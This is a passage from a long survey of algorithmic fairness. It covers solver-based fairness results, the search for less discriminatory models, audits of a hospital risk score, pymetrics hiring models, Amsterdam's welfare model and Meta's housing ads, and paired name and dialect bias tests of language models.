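Bell and colleagues then looked for near-solutions in five real datasets, including school examinations in Ukraine and loans in Taiwan. For each of 32 combinations of outcome and group, they used a solver to pick a list of people that kept PPV, FPR and FNR within the limits. At least one list length worked in 29 of the combinations. A large difference in base rates did not always prevent this. On a US travel-time task, the base rates of racial groups ranged from 49% to 69%, and lists containing 5% to 55% of the people worked.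 On a German exam in Ukraine, with base rates of 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones, no list worked. Splitting people into finer groups, such as Black women and white men, makes the task harder because the largest difference in base rates can only stay the same or grow.

These results are weaker than they may sound. The solver was given everyone's outcome in advance, so the results show only that a suitable list exists. Bell and colleagues leave open how to find a model that would produce such a list from the information available beforehand. A margin in percentage points is also easy to meet when a system flags few people. In the earlier example with base rates of 50% and 30%, suppose the tool keeps its PPV of 70% but flags only 10% of reoffenders. Its false positive rates are then 4.3% and 1.8%, which differ by less than five points even though the first is more than twice the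 second.

Researchers have also measured how much closing a single gap reduces accuracy, and in some public programmes it barely does. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four settings in which an organisation can help only a limited number of people or places. A county in Kansas could offer mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail, and El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find the 10,000 students in one region who were most likely to drop out. The other two settings were housing inspections in San Jose, California, and a hypothetical scheme to help teachers whose crowdfunding requests might fail.

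The researchers set out to equalise recall, the share of people in need whom a programme reaches (1 − FNR). Before correction, recall in the Kansas programme was about 50% higher for white people than for others, and the disparity in El Salvador reached 250%. The researchers gave each group its own cut-off, chosen on earlier data so that recall was equal and the total number of places stayed the same. They then tested the cut-offs on later data. Recall became much more equal, and the share of places that went to people in need changed by less than one percentage point in all four settings.

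The likely reason is that people just above and just below a cut-off have similar needs. Suppose the Kansas programme moves 40 of its 500 places from people with a 50% risk of returning to jail to people with a 45% risk. On average, it would reach two fewer people who will return, which lowers their share of the places by 0.4 percentage points. Rodolfa and colleagues offer this kind of explanation as a hypothesis, and expect larger losses in programmes with more places or where the data predict much less well for one group. They also equalised only one measure. A lender or employer that set different cut-offs by race would invite a claim of disparate treatment.

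### Equally accurate models with different gaps

A company may be able to narrow a gap without separate cut-offs by choosing a different model. Suppose the insurance company has 100 male and 100 female applicants, and 50 of each would be good workers. It has trained two models, and each judges 80% of the men and 80% of the women correctly. The first model wrongly passes 20 men and wrongly rejects 20 women, so 70 men and 30 women get interviews, and the impact ratio is 0.43. The second makes ten errors of each kind in each group, so 50 men and 50 women get interviews, and the ratio is 1.

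Researchers call this model multiplicity. It arises partly because training involves arbitrary choices, such as which records to sample, which columns to include and how to order the data. A developer who looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer the second model and may never notice it exists.

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that when a model has a disparate impact, an equally accurate one with a smaller gap in selection rates almost always exists. This matters in US law because a company that has justified its practice can still lose a disparate-impact case if the person suing shows that an alternative would serve the same purpose with less disparity. The paper calls for courts and regulators to make companies search for such models themselves, because companies have the data and already train and compare many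 models to find the most accurate one.

An independent monitor ran one such search at Upstart, an online lender that had agreed to have its model tested. The monitor found that Black applicants had significantly lower approval rates than white ones. It tried different subsets of the model's inputs and different training settings, and found several models with smaller gaps. Their performance fell within the range of uncertainty around the original model's result, which the monitor took as a strong argument that they were good enough. Upstart objected that the alternative would make its predictions unacceptably less accurate, and declined to adopt the monitor's approach. The two sides never agreed on how to decide whether two models perform equally well.

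*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) proves that accuracy and equal selection conflict only at high levels of accuracy. This weakens another objection companies might raise, that the search is futile because the two conflict. The paper scores a model by the share of true positives it selects minus a weighted share of true negatives it selects. In the earlier example of two groups of 1,000 with base rates of 50% and 30%, a perfect model selects 500 people from the first group and 300 from the second. It scores 1 when both kinds of error are weighted equally. The way to equalise the numbers that lowers the score least is to select 200 more people from the second group. These are 17% of all the true negatives, so the score falls to 0.83. For any model that scores 0.83 or less, a model with no gap and at least the same score is therefore possible.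 A model that selects 70% of the true positives and 20% of the true negatives scores only 0.5, far below that limit.

Someone could construct this rival only by knowing the outcomes in advance, as with the lists in Bell and colleagues' experiments. Even with full knowledge of the population, finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. But Laufer and colleagues also show that a company with that knowledge could efficiently get as close to the best model as it likes.

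Their experiments with a simple search give a better idea of what a company can expect. They retrained models up to 100 times with different random samples or settings, picked the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on one set of data, and tested it on another. On a dataset that records who earns more than $50,000 a year, this reduced the gap by an average of 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points. Random forest models also became slightly more useful, while logistic regression models became slightly less useful. On a smaller German credit dataset, where the gap was already small, the search produced no significant improvement.

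A company also needs to know when it may stop searching for a less discriminatory model. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) consider another model worth training as long as the expected reduction in the gap justifies the cost. Their method calculates an upper limit on what one more model is likely to gain, which the company could show to a court. On credit and housing data, each additional model after about 60 improved the result by only hundredths of a percent, and in several cases fewer than ten models were enough. The limit applies only to repetitions of the same training procedure, so collecting new information or choosing a different label might still achieve more.

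Someone who sues a company can misuse the search too. If no two applicants are identical, they can always write a rule that is perfectly accurate on one set of past records and has no gap on another, such as a rule that stores the right answers for the first set and accepts everyone in the second. Such a rule would be worthless for new applicants. Laufer and colleagues therefore argue that a court should ask how an alternative can reasonably be expected to perform in future, and that no formula can settle this completely.

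### Whether fairness requires these measures

The theorems are less troubling if some of the measures are not requirements of fairness. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) considers eleven of them and uses a game with coins to argue that none is necessary for a fair prediction, except perhaps calibration.

Suppose 20 people in each of two rooms are about to flip weighted coins, each labeled with its true chance of landing heads. In room A, 12 coins have a 75% chance and eight have a 12.5% chance. In room B, ten have a 60% chance and ten have a 40% chance. The expected number of heads is ten in each room, so the base rates are equal. The best possible predictor reads the label and predicts heads whenever the chance is above 50%. In room A, its expected false positive rate is 30%, its false negative rate is 10%, and its positive predictive value is 75%. In room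 B, the figures are 40%, 40%, and 60%. Yet the predictor seems unfair to nobody, because its probabilities are perfectly calibrated, it ignores which room a person is in, and it uses all the available information.

The error rates differ because the coins in room B are harder to predict, and Hedden concludes that such a gap does not in itself make a predictor unfair. The gap may still be evidence of unfairness that someone should investigate. Hedden also distinguishes a prediction from its use, since a court could use a fair prediction for an unfair purpose.

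*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a reply that the game differs morally from most real predictions. A coin's label gives that coin's own chance of landing heads, whereas a defendant's risk score comes from the records of other people who resemble him, and how well it fits him depends on what those records contain. If a court has poorer information about one group, innocent members of that group may suffer more false alarms even when the scores are calibrated. Calibration alone is also a weak safeguard, because a tool could achieve it while judging people entirely by their group, giving everyone in one group a score of 50% and everyone in the other 30%. The reply gives a good reason not to apply the verdict on coins directly to COMPAS, but it does not prove that fairness requires equal error rates.

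Another way to avoid the conflict is to require something weaker than calibration. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose a condition called Spanning, which every calibrated score meets. Unlike calibration, Spanning is compatible with equal error rates even outside the trivial cases. But with Spanning alone, a score of 70% may not mean the same thing in both groups.

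## Decision systems in use, before and after correction

A proof can establish that a kind of bias is possible, but measuring it in a working system requires the operator's records, which companies rarely release. Researchers and journalists have obtained such records for a hospital programme, a recruitment company, a public employment agency and a city's welfare office. A legal settlement also gave an outside reviewer access to data on Meta's housing advertisements. In every case except the employment agency, someone also tried to correct the system.

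### A health programme that predicted cost

Many US hospitals run care management programmes for patients with complex needs, who get dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The records included the software's risk scores, diagnoses, laboratory results and costs. The software did not use race. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider anyone else in the top 45%.

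At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score. To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulated swaps raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

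The cause was the label the software was built to predict, which was each patient's medical costs for the coming year. It predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because they received less care. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for this, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' own prejudices. An auditor who checked the scores only against costs would have found almost nothing wrong. The diagnoses and laboratory results exposed the bias because they measured patients' health rather than their costs.

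The researchers then trained three new models on the same kind of data, again without race, and changed only the label. They tested each model on patients it had not seen.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
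| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The share stayed below the simulation's 46.5%, partly because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a hospital cannot know in advance. Predicting illness also identified fewer of the most expensive patients, so a hospital that mainly wants to save money might still prefer to predict cost.

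Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores. Chance could easily explain that difference. If the hospital had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score, the share would have been 26.9%.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A new label that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers and the manufacturer planned to include an improved label in a later version of the software. The 84% reduction comes from past records, so it does not measure a change in whom hospitals enrolled.

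The new label may still understate how sick Black patients are, though by less than the old one did. Doctors can only record an illness in a patient they see, and Black patients made fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.3 a year compared with 4.9). If this left more of their illnesses undiagnosed, the true gap in health was larger than the study measured.

### Hiring models that pass only on average

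The hospital software's manufacturer learned of the problem from outsiders, whereas Pymetrics, which built hiring models for large employers, tried to remove bias from each model before using it. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed the outcomes of about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Pymetrics supplied the data and could ask the researchers to remove confidential information, but could not veto their findings.

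Pymetrics assessed applicants using 12 or 16 short online games rather than a CV. The games measured traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each role, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The model therefore scored applicants on their resemblance to staff the employer had already chosen, and recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average it rejected 41.8% of the applicants for a position, and an employer with thousands of applications was unlikely to reconsider them.

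Pymetrics had some evidence that its precautions worked. In a study the company funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that their training included constraints against adverse impact. The overall selection rates also looked acceptable. The models recommended 58.3% of white, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was 52.5 ÷ 58.3 = 0.90, above the four-fifths rule's minimum of 0.8.

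The US guidelines, however, apply the rule to each job. Bommasani and colleagues applied it this way and found adverse impact on Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data (10.62%). These positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black candidates, and 30.70% of Black candidates applied to at least one of them. Adverse impact on Asian applicants appeared in 5.32% of positions, which received 14.74% of Asian candidates' applications. If both groups had been recommended for these positions at the rate of the most selected group, 11,513 more applications from Black candidates and 29,320 more from Asian candidates would have succeeded.

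Averaging can hide such gaps in two ways. Gaps in opposite directions may cancel out, as they would if one model favoured white applicants and another favoured Black ones. But the average can look fair even if every position disadvantages the same group. Suppose a vendor screens applicants for a warehouse, which accepts most people, and a bank, which does not:

| Position | White applicants passed | Black applicants passed | Black rate ÷ white rate |
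|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 80 of 100 (80%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Bank | 120 of 300 (40%) | 28 of 100 (28%) | 0.70 |
| Both together | 200 of 400 (50%) | 208 of 400 (52%) | 1.04 |

Both positions fail the four-fifths rule, but the combined figures slightly favour Black applicants because most of them applied to the warehouse. In the pymetrics data, even grouping positions by occupation hid most of the problem. Only architecture and engineering had an average ratio below 0.8. New York City's guidance on bias audits does not distinguish between combined figures and figures for each position.

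Testing hundreds of positions also produces false alarms. If all 772 positions were fair, a significance test that wrongly flags 5% of fair positions would still flag about 39. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter standard when fewer positions would be flagged, so that on average no more than about 5% of the flagged positions are false alarms. The correction reduced the number of positions flagged for adverse impact on Black applicants from 136 (17.6%) to 82. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected count may still matter to a regulator, which can choose individual employers to investigate.

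A more serious limitation is that race is missing for about 60% of applicants. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask about it. The researchers did not guess the missing values, and they left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. They expect the true number of affected people to be higher than their count, which seems right because the count excludes everyone whose race is unknown. But the figure of 10.62% could be too high or too low, because the positions they left out may differ from the rest.

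*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, August 2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, found a similar pattern by following candidates through every stage of selection. It examined about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from 2017 to 2022, using the method of Eticas.ai, the auditing organisation where Galdón-Clavell works. An employer sends the agency a vacancy, an analyst turns it into search terms, and a commercial platform returns matching profiles. The analyst then makes a shortlist, from which the employer chooses. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that chance could explain. But for full-time jobs, analysts shortlisted 9.00% of women and 11.87% of men, a ratio of 0.76. For jobs paying between €15,000 and €24,000 the ratio was 0.79, while part-time and low-paid jobs had no such gap. People aged 55 and over were 15.6%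 of the city's workforce but did not appear in the data. The audit could not separate the effects of the platform, the analysts and the applicants, because the vendor kept its matching method secret and the data did not include qualifications or experience.

### Rejection by every employer

When many employers buy models from one company, all of them may reject the same person. Pymetrics stored each applicant's game results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, the figure would have been about 3% (0.418⁴). In a more careful comparison using each position's actual rejection rate, Bommasani and colleagues found more people rejected everywhere than expected by chance, whatever the number of applications. The share was 4% among people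 who applied to exactly ten positions, but that is only about 20 of 522 people.

The researchers found 42 models in use at more than one company. Someone who applied to two companies that shared a model would get the same score twice, but few people did this. Most of the excess probably came from different models that gave similar weight to the same game results.

For comparison, the researchers used an earlier experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants ignored by every company was about what would be expected if the companies had decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues take this as evidence that the excess comes from relying on a single vendor. It is weaker evidence than it seems, because the experimenters designed the invented applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ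 in ability, so independent employers might all reject a weak one.

A simulation partly answers this objection. Pymetrics ran 939 of the real applicants through 495 of its models, including those for jobs they had never applied to. At least 52 models recommended each applicant, so nobody was unsuitable for every job by the company's standard. But people do not apply everywhere, and when the researchers limited each person to models that had also assessed similar applicants, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. Discrimination law may offer no remedy, since people rejected everywhere they apply need not share a race, sex or age.

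### Amsterdam's welfare model

Pymetrics built safeguards into its models before release, whereas Amsterdam corrected a model after measuring its bias and then tested the corrected version on real applicants. Caseworkers in the city read welfare applications and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to take over this screening so that investigators would look into fewer people and find more errors.

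The newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project together. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives their account of it, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out the analysis. The city gave the journalists the code and several versions of the model. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran their tests itself and sent back the totals. The city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, so small differences in the figures mean little.

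Smart Check learned from about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and likely proxies for them, such as postcode. Each past case was labelled by whether the application had been worth investigating, which the city admitted was partly a matter of opinion. More than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

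Lighthouse calculated several measures of fairness for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

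The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and against Dutch applicants by the last. The figures imply base rates of about 47% and 60%, so no correction could have equalised every measure unless it eliminated all the model's mistakes. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

In a trial without consequences for applicants, the first version was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag non-Western nationals as Western nationals. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing a model, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

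The data scientists then reweighted the training data. If the data contained 100 people with a Western nationality, 40 of them labeled worth investigating, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, 60 of them labeled worth investigating, they would give each of the 40 a weight of 1.25 and each of the 60 a weight of about 0.83, so that both groups count as 50. They would weight the people labeled not worth investigating so that both groups again count as 50. Nationality and the label are then unrelated in the weighted data, so the model is less likely to learn a connection between them from proxies. The method removes the difference between the groups from the training data whether or not the old investigations were accurate.

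After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants in the trial data, and in internal tests it identified the right cases 20% more accurately. But the share of flags that were wrong differed more between the two groups than before. The city had not tested whether the model treated parents differently. The first version had wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and reweighting made this worse.

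In 2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. The bias returned, but in the opposite direction. Smart Check was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding those worth investigating.

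Lighthouse attributes the excess flags to a cut-off that was too low for ordinary applicants, who need investigation far less often than the people in the training data. A higher cut-off could have fixed that, but Lighthouse found no such simple explanation for the reversal. The applicants may have changed, or the weights may have fitted the old data too closely. Chance may also have contributed. If half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of everyone, a gap of 22% between the sexes would arise by chance about one time in ten. If the model wrongly flagged 30%, such a gap would arise by chance about one time in a hundred.

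The project's manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. Team members wanted about another year to improve it. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said it would have been hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that "contained enormous bias". When the pilot ended, the city had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consulting firm. The Dutch Algorithm Register's entry, *Researchworthiness*, lists Smart Check as out of use but still describes the model as treating groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose decisions it had found to be biased.

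### Meta's housing advertisements

Amsterdam's correction was in live use for a few months, while Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, agreed to correct its delivery of US housing advertisements under court supervision for several years. Advertisers choose who is eligible to see an advertisement, but Meta's software decides which of those people see it. The US government sued in June 2022, alleging that this software relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta settled within days and paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the housing law. It also stopped using an audience tool for housing advertisements and built a correction called the Variance Reduction System.

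"Variance" here means the difference in demographic makeup between the users who were eligible to see an advertisement and those who saw it. If half of the eligible users are women but women receive 62% of the views, the variance by sex is 12 points. The system checks these shares while an advertisement is running and adjusts who sees it next. Meta estimates race from surnames and places of residence, so the correction for race can only be as accurate as those estimates.

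Techyes' *Meta equitable ads system settlement* reported that, by the end of 2023, Meta had to keep the variance at 10% or less by sex for 91.7% of the housing advertisements covered, and by estimated race and ethnicity for 81.0% of them. Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and the Justice Department accepted, calculated the variance independently. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) reported that the firm's first review had confirmed compliance, and announced plans to extend the system to job and credit advertisements. Guidehouse issued its fifth report in October 2024 and revised it that December. According to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, court oversight was to run until June 27, 2026.

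Meta can meet the targets without more people hearing about housing. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts* points out that the settlement counts views instead of people. Suppose equal numbers of men and women are eligible, and 600 men and 300 women each see an advertisement once. Meta could equalise the views by showing it to the same 300 women a second time, but no more women would learn about the home. It could also show the advertisement to 300 fewer men, which would remove the gap without helping any woman. The settlement permits such reductions, and it allows Meta to apply the correction only to small advertisers.

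The evaluation also tested the system with real advertisements, where it reduced variance but raised what advertisers paid for each person they reached. An advertiser with a fixed budget would reach fewer people. These experiments suggest that a company could meet its targets while giving fewer people access to housing advertisements, though they do not establish that Meta used every loophole.

### What the operators' records leave out

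Access to a system's records lets researchers look for the cause of a gap as well as measure it. Obermeyer and colleagues could have found that Black patients were sicker at the same score without knowing what the algorithm was trained to predict, but they would have had to guess why. Pymetrics' models would have appeared to pass the four-fifths rule if there had been no separate results for each position. Amsterdam's records also made it possible to compare the model with the caseworkers it was meant to replace.

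Such access depends on the operator's cooperation and can expire. Bommasani and colleagues could use the pymetrics data only until the end of 2025 and could not share it, so other researchers cannot easily recheck the results. The team worries that its findings will discourage other companies from sharing data or asking applicants about race, and suggests that lawmakers consider requiring companies to give researchers access.

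Even complete records of a system's decisions are not enough to tell whether it chose the right people. Bommasani and colleagues had no data on how well applicants would have done the job, how accurately the models identified good employees, or whom the employers finally hired. Adverse impact can be enough to begin an investigation, but the researchers could not tell from their data whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well. In Amsterdam, city employees decided which flags were mistakes. The training labels came from the same kind of judgement, so the test could repeat any prejudice in those judgements.

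The hospital study came closest to an answer, because doctors and laboratories recorded patients' health whether or not they joined the programme. But the programme was meant to help the patients who would benefit most, and the study relied on the hospitals' assumption that these were the sickest. To test that assumption, a hospital would have to offer some places at random to patients with similar scores, and later compare the health of those who were offered a place with the health of those who were not.

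## Paired tests of language models

The studies of pymetrics and Amsterdam compared groups of real people, who differ in many ways besides race and sex. A paired test removes those other differences. A researcher submits two cases that differ only in a sign of group membership, such as the applicant's name, and compares the results. The researcher does not need an operator's records, and a language model answers within seconds, so one study can cover hundreds of thousands of decisions.

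### The human benchmark

Economists used the method on employers long before anyone used it on language models. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés. Half had distinctively white names, such as Emily Walsh, and half had distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha Washington. The researchers took the first names from birth records and asked people in Chicago which race each name suggested. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are distinctively Black in the records but were not recognised as such by many people.

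Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. The gap of 3.2 percentage points was about as large as the effect of eight more years of work experience. Names were assigned to résumés at random, so they must have caused the gap. Surveys of real workers cannot settle whether such a gap is discrimination, because employers see things about applicants that researchers don't. Better qualifications did not close the gap. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding ones.

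*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) found a smaller gap in its 83,000 applications to large US companies. The companies contacted 25.1% of applicants with White-sounding names and 23.0% of those with Black-sounding names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women did equally well on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

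An employer who received the same résumé twice under different names would become suspicious, so both experiments also varied other details at random and relied on averages. A language model that reads each application in a separate conversation has no memory of the last one, so a tester can submit the same application twice and change only the name.

### Fourteen models as hiring managers

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran paired tests on 14 models from eight developers. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each, making 24,024 pairs. The profiles in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in whether the name sounded White or Black. The researchers prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get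 a phone interview, and set it to always give its most probable answer. They then ran the same test for sex with 48,048 pairs, on every model except Grok.

In the table, a positive race gap favours White-sounding names and a positive sex gap favours men. Parentheses mark gaps that are not statistically significant at the 5% level. The last column, calculated from the study's counts, gives the share of race pairs in which the two candidates got different answers.

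| Model | Race gap (points) | Sex gap (points) | Race pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | (−0.35) | −5.80 | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 | −1.85 | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 | −0.84 | 15.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | −0.41 | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | (−0.16) | −0.53 | 3.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | (−0.03) | 8.1% |
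| GPT-oss-120b | (−0.16) | −0.68 | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 | 9.2% |
| Grok-4.1-fast | −0.40 | not tested | 6.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04 | −0.63 | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | (−0.14) | (+0.11) | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | −0.67 | 5.9% |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that favoured White-sounding names, and the only one that significantly favoured men. Of the 13 models released since the start of 2024, nine favoured Black-sounding names and four had no significant gap. Under a stricter standard that accounts for testing 14 models at once, the results for Gemini and Grok could also be due to chance, which leaves seven that favoured Black-sounding names. Ten of the 12 newer models in the sex test favoured women.

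Only pairs with different answers can reveal a gap. GPT-3.5-turbo approved only the White-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the Black-sounding name in 443, and (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 is 2.12%. If race made no difference, the two counts should be about equal. McNemar's test measures how far apart they are, with b and c as the two counts:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about one time in 20. The value is about 186 for GPT-3.5-turbo and about 0.5 for GPT-oss-120b, which has counts of 1,382 and 1,421.

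GPT-oss-120b therefore has no significant race gap, yet the name changed its answer in more than one in nine pairs. The changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out. Some of them may have nothing to do with race, because any small edit to a prompt can change a close decision. A tester could find out how many by swapping one White-sounding name for another, but Gao and colleagues do not report this comparison.

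They describe GPT-3.5-turbo's race gap as larger than the human one, which they give as 1.6 percentage points. But Kline and colleagues' own overall estimate is 2.1 points, so the two gaps are about equal. Their practical effects differ, because the human employers contacted about a quarter of applicants, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo approved 91%. In relative terms, a White-sounding name raised the chance of success by about 9% with the employers and about 2% with the model. However, the model rejected Black-sounding names about a quarter more often than White-sounding ones.

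None of the race gaps comes close to failing the four-fifths rule, and the lowest impact ratio is about 0.93, for Llama-3.1-8B. But Claude 3 Haiku's sex gap would fail it. That model approved only 25% of candidates, so a gap of 5.8 points means it approved about 22% of men and 28% of women, a ratio of 0.79.

### How far the reversal can be trusted

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training at first pushed models past neutrality, into favouring Black-sounding and female names, and that better methods have since brought them closer to neutral. The OpenAI models fit this explanation, with race gaps of +2.12, −0.61 and −0.14 in order of release. But GLM-5.1, the newest model in the study, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black-sounding names. The researchers also did not compare any model before and after post-training, so they could not test the explanation directly.

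The evidence for the older bias comes from a single model, GPT-3.5-turbo. Veldanda and colleagues ran a similar test on a few models in 2023 and detected no gap by race or sex, though Gao and colleagues object that the résumés in that test differed in more than the name. Gao and colleagues also found that models which favour Black-sounding names tend to favour women. The correlation between the two gaps is about 0.3 across the 13 models with both results, but it disappears when GPT-3.5-turbo is excluded.

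The test was also much simpler than real hiring. Each model received the company's name, the job title, the location and the date, but no description of the work, so it had little basis for judging whether a candidate was suitable. Every model got the same prompt, although other researchers have found that apparently neutral models can become biased again when the prompt includes details about the company. The models had to answer in one word, and the researchers turned off the reasoning that GPT-5.4-mini can do before it answers. They did not test the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. For unexplained reasons, GPT-oss-120b approved 13% of candidates in the race test but 45% in the sex test, although the prompt was the same and the profiles were similar.

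A yes-or-no answer can also hide a preference. If a model gives one candidate a 95% probability of "yes" and an otherwise identical candidate 60%, both get a "yes", but an employer who ranks applicants and interviews the top ten would still see the difference. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) tested a ranking program of the kind recruiters use. The researchers work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, which has an interest in the result. They wrote 100 base résumés for five jobs and made nine variants with signs of characteristics such as sex, age or disability. The scores and shortlists stayed within the team's limits for every variant, but a measure of how far candidates moved in the ranking and a measure of ranking quality each gave a borderline result. One of these results came from the neutral résumés, which had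 no added sign of any group. An auditor who did not test neutral résumés could mistake a weakness of the program for bias.

### Dialect as a signal of race

The 2004 experiment with Emily and Lakisha is famous, so a developer who wants a model to treat applicants equally would probably think of names first and may pay less attention to subtler signals. *The myth of neutrality in Generative AI* (2026), an article from the Swiss technical university EPFL, gives an example from image generators. In 2024, a request for an American child with a toy typically produced a happy, well-dressed child, while a request for an Iraqi child produced a boy with a broken toy in a devastated place. By 2025 the pictures looked more balanced, but the children's clothes and features still differed.

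Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, used dialect as a signal of race. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English and translated each into Standard American English. They put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says this tends to be" and measured the probability the model assigned to various next words. If "lazy" has a probability of 2% after the first version and 1% after the second, the model associates laziness with African American English, even though the prompt never mentions race. The team also compared unrelated tweets in the two dialects and found similar results.

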